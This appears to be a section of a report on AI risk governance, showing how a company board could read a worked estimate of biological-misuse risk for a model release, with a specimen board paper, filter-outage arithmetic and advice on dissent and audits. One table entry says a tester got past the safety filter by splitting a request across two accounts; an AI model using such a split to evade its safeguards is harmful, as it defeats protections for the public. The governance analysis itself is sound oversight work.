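In this example, which uses invented figures, a company wants to release a new model to the public. Its staff estimate a 1% chance that, over the next year, somebody will make an attempt that would cause a catastrophe unless the company's filter stopped it. In tests, the filter stops 99% of such attempts, so the estimated risk for the year is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000.

| Filter | Share of attempts that get through | Yearly risk |
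| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 99%, on all year | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stops 90%, on all year | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stops 99%, off for eleven months of twelve | 91.75% | About 1 in 109 |

With the filter off for eleven months of the year, an attempt has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting no filter and a 1 in 12 chance of meeting one that lets 1% through. The risk is about 92 times higher than with the filter on all year, although the filter's test result is the same. Even turning the filter off for less than four days a year doubles the risk.

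Staff don't know which of these cases applies. They estimate an 80% chance that the filter works as tested, a 15% chance that it stops only 90% of attempts because real attackers are more skilled than the testers, and a 5% chance of an eleven-month outage like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The average risk, weighted by these chances, is about 1 in 1,450, and two-thirds of it comes from the possible outage. If the board had decided in advance to accept a risk of no more than 1 in 2,000, the model would pass on the first calculation but fail on the weighted average.

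The company can fix this fairly easily. If engineers send a planted request through every platform each day, no outage can go unnoticed for long. Without the eleven-month outage, the average falls to about 1 in 4,100, which is within the board's limit. The directors would have a good reason to delay the release until the daily test was running, without having to settle any argument about the 1%.

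A board paper for this model might contain these entries.

| Item | Specimen entry |
| --- | --- |
| Exact claim and time span | The chance that someone uses the public model in 2027 to cause a biological attack that kills at least 10,000 people is about 1 in 1,450. This is the absolute risk, after safeguards. |
| Elicitation from people | Seven specialists, three of them employees, put the chance of a dangerous attempt between 0.3% and 3%, with an average of 1%. Two others declined because they thought the question had no meaningful answer. |
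| Capability elicitation | The test model did not refuse dangerous requests. Its score was still rising after three weeks of work. |
| Key assumption | The filter runs on all traffic. Owner: head of safeguards. Last test: 40 days ago, on the public app only. Effect of an eleven-month failure: risk of about 1 in 109. |
| Evidence that points the other way | One tester got past the filter by splitting a request between two accounts. |
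| Range and its source | From 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 480, based on the specialists' lowest and highest answers. The range leaves out threat models that nobody has described. |
| Changes of method | The last report assumed that the filter always worked as tested. The old method gives 1 in 10,000 on the same evidence. |
| Reviewer's terms | An outside laboratory had ten days. It saw the test results but no traffic logs. The company paid it and could redact its review but not block it. |
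| Unedited dissent | A researcher's memo, attached in full, argues that the filter stops only 80% of skilled attackers. |
| What would change the decision | Management recommends release once the daily test is running on every platform. It will withdraw the model if new evidence puts the average risk above 1 in 2,000. |

### Numbers and false precision

The claim has to specify a harm and how likely it is. A test result is not enough, because a capability score is only an input to a risk model, as Touzet and colleagues point out. Rating the risk "low" is not enough either, unless the board paper defines "low".

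The estimate of 1 in 1,450 looks far more exact than it is, because it depends on the opinions of seven people. The FDIC recommended giving a range in such cases to avoid "spurious precision". Management could round the specimen's range to "between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500" without losing anything useful. The specimen's comparisons are more reliable than the estimate, because losing the filter for eleven months multiplies the risk by 92 whether the chance of an attempt is 1% or 0.01%. A director who doesn't trust the 1% can therefore still see what the company should fix.

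Rounding doesn't help if the specialists are guessing, because directors may still anchor on a number that means very little. If staff have no basis for an estimate, they should write that down and propose controls that don't depend on one. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A board could likewise require the daily filter test for every release, however low the estimated risk.

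### Which assumptions to show

Directors can check several entries without technical training. For example, the specimen gives the date of the last filter test and shows that staff tested only the public app, so any director can ask the person it names about the other platforms. Judging whether three weeks of capability elicitation were enough takes more expertise, so the board's adviser or a technically trained director should look at that entry first.

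Full entries for eight threat models with ten assumptions each would cover 80 assumptions, which could overwhelm a part-time board. Staff can shorten the list to those that could reverse the decision on their own. In the example, once the daily test is running, the risk exceeds the board's limit if the chance of an attempt is above about 2%, if the filter stops less than 95% of attempts on average, or if the filter is off for more than nine days a year.

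These break-even values also show which disagreements matter. At least one specialist put the chance of an attempt at 3%, which would reverse the decision. Directors should hear from that person before they vote. They can spend less time on whether the chance is 0.3% or 1%, because the model passes with either.

Boards can also stop paying attention to reports that always look the same. RIMS (2016), an association of risk managers, warned that the risks on dashboards and heat maps usually change so little that directors come to see the reports as routine. A board paper could avoid this by putting changes on the first page, including assumptions that failed since the last report and new evidence against the rating.

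When American regulators revised the insurers' manual in 2026, life insurers objected in a letter that a standard presentation could "obscure important company-specific context" (NAIC, *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group*, 2026). An AI company's board could likewise lose important context if it required one formula for biological weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned models. The board can avoid most of this problem by requiring every report to answer the same questions and letting staff choose a suitable method for each risk. It can then also notice more easily when an answer disappears from one report to the next.

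### Dissent, secrets and lawsuits

Staff who disagree with an estimate should write their own dissent of up to two pages and send it to the internal auditors or the board's secretary. Executives can add a reply but can't edit the dissent. In the example, if the researcher is right that the filter stops only 80% of skilled attackers, and every dangerous attempt comes from such people, the risk is 1 in 500, four times the board's limit. An empty dissent section could mean everybody agrees or nobody dared to write, so directors should also learn how many people had the chance to comment.

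Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but directors rarely need those details. For example, directors need to know how often a filter fails and where it doesn't run, but they don't need to know which wording gets past it. A director or the board's adviser can read the full test records on the company's equipment. If staff have to withhold something from directors, they should at least describe it and list the conclusions that depend on it.

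If the paper includes the dissent, stockholders could quote it in a lawsuit. Delaware narrowed their rights to inspect company records in 2025, but those rights still cover materials that directors receive in connection with their decisions. Leaving out the dissent would give the company limited protection, though, because the researcher's memo would still exist and a court could order the company to hand it over. Directors would be in a better position if they had read the objection and recorded an answer than if their paper had left it out.

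American insurers have more protection. State law keeps the reports they file with regulators confidential, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 176V* addresses testimony about these reports in private lawsuits. Lawmakers could give similar protection to candid assessments that AI companies file with a regulator. The protection should cover the assessment but not the underlying facts, because otherwise a company could hide an incident by describing it in the assessment.

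### Papers written to pass

Once a board sets a limit of 1 in 2,000, management has a reason to produce estimates just below it. Staff could do this without lying, by repeatedly choosing the more favourable of two reasonable assumptions. If five such choices each lower the estimate by 30%, together they reduce it to about a sixth.

Directors can make it harder for management to relax the standard after seeing the results by agreeing on the last entry in the specimen before the tests begin. If everyone has accepted that an average success rate below 95% would stop the release, management can't easily decide afterwards that 93% is good enough. The entry on changes of method helps the board see whether management might have chosen a new method to get approval. In the specimen, the new method raises the estimate about sevenfold, which gives no reason to suspect this. When a new method lowers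 the estimate, the board should ask for an independent check before relying on it.

Internal auditors can also rework some of the calculations from the raw data. They should start with the ones that could reverse the decision, because random checks would miss a lot. If auditors pick one calculation at random each quarter from all 20 in a paper, a single faulty one has an 81% chance of going unchecked for the year.

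A separate team could make its own estimate before seeing management's, so that directors can compare the two. The FDIC recommended such comparisons but warned that a close match can give false comfort. Two teams that use the same tests and consult the same specialists will tend to agree even if both are wrong. Directors would therefore often learn more from a disagreement.

An outside review can give false comfort too, so the board paper should state the reviewer's terms next to the verdict. The laboratory in the example never saw the traffic logs, so its agreement with management is no evidence about outages, which account for two-thirds of the risk. The FDIC told banks to agree on a written scope of work with outside reviewers and to have someone on staff who could understand and evaluate their findings. At an AI company, that person could be the head of internal audit.

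### Whether a board can carry this burden

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued after OpenAI's 2023 crisis that corporate governance cannot be relied on to control catastrophic AI risk. The crisis supports this view. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company took him back after almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Better board papers would have improved the directors' case, but might not have changed the outcome.

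Accurate estimates also don't change what a company gains from taking a risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the company is worth $1 trillion, and the new model would earn $2 billion a year. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,450, the expected damage is about $6.9 billion a year. But the owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is about $690 million a year, less than the model would earn. A board that cared only about the owners would therefore release the model, even if it had an excellent paper and believed it.

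Tallarita's argument is a strong reason not to rely on directors alone. Directors still need good information, because they are among the few people who can stop a release today. The argument is also a reason to share the paper with readers outside the company. The NAIC expects the report an insurer sends to regulators to be consistent with what it tells its own senior management or board. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar system for AI, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A regulator with the specimen paper could then hold the company to 1 in 2,000 even if its directors had voted to accept a higher risk.
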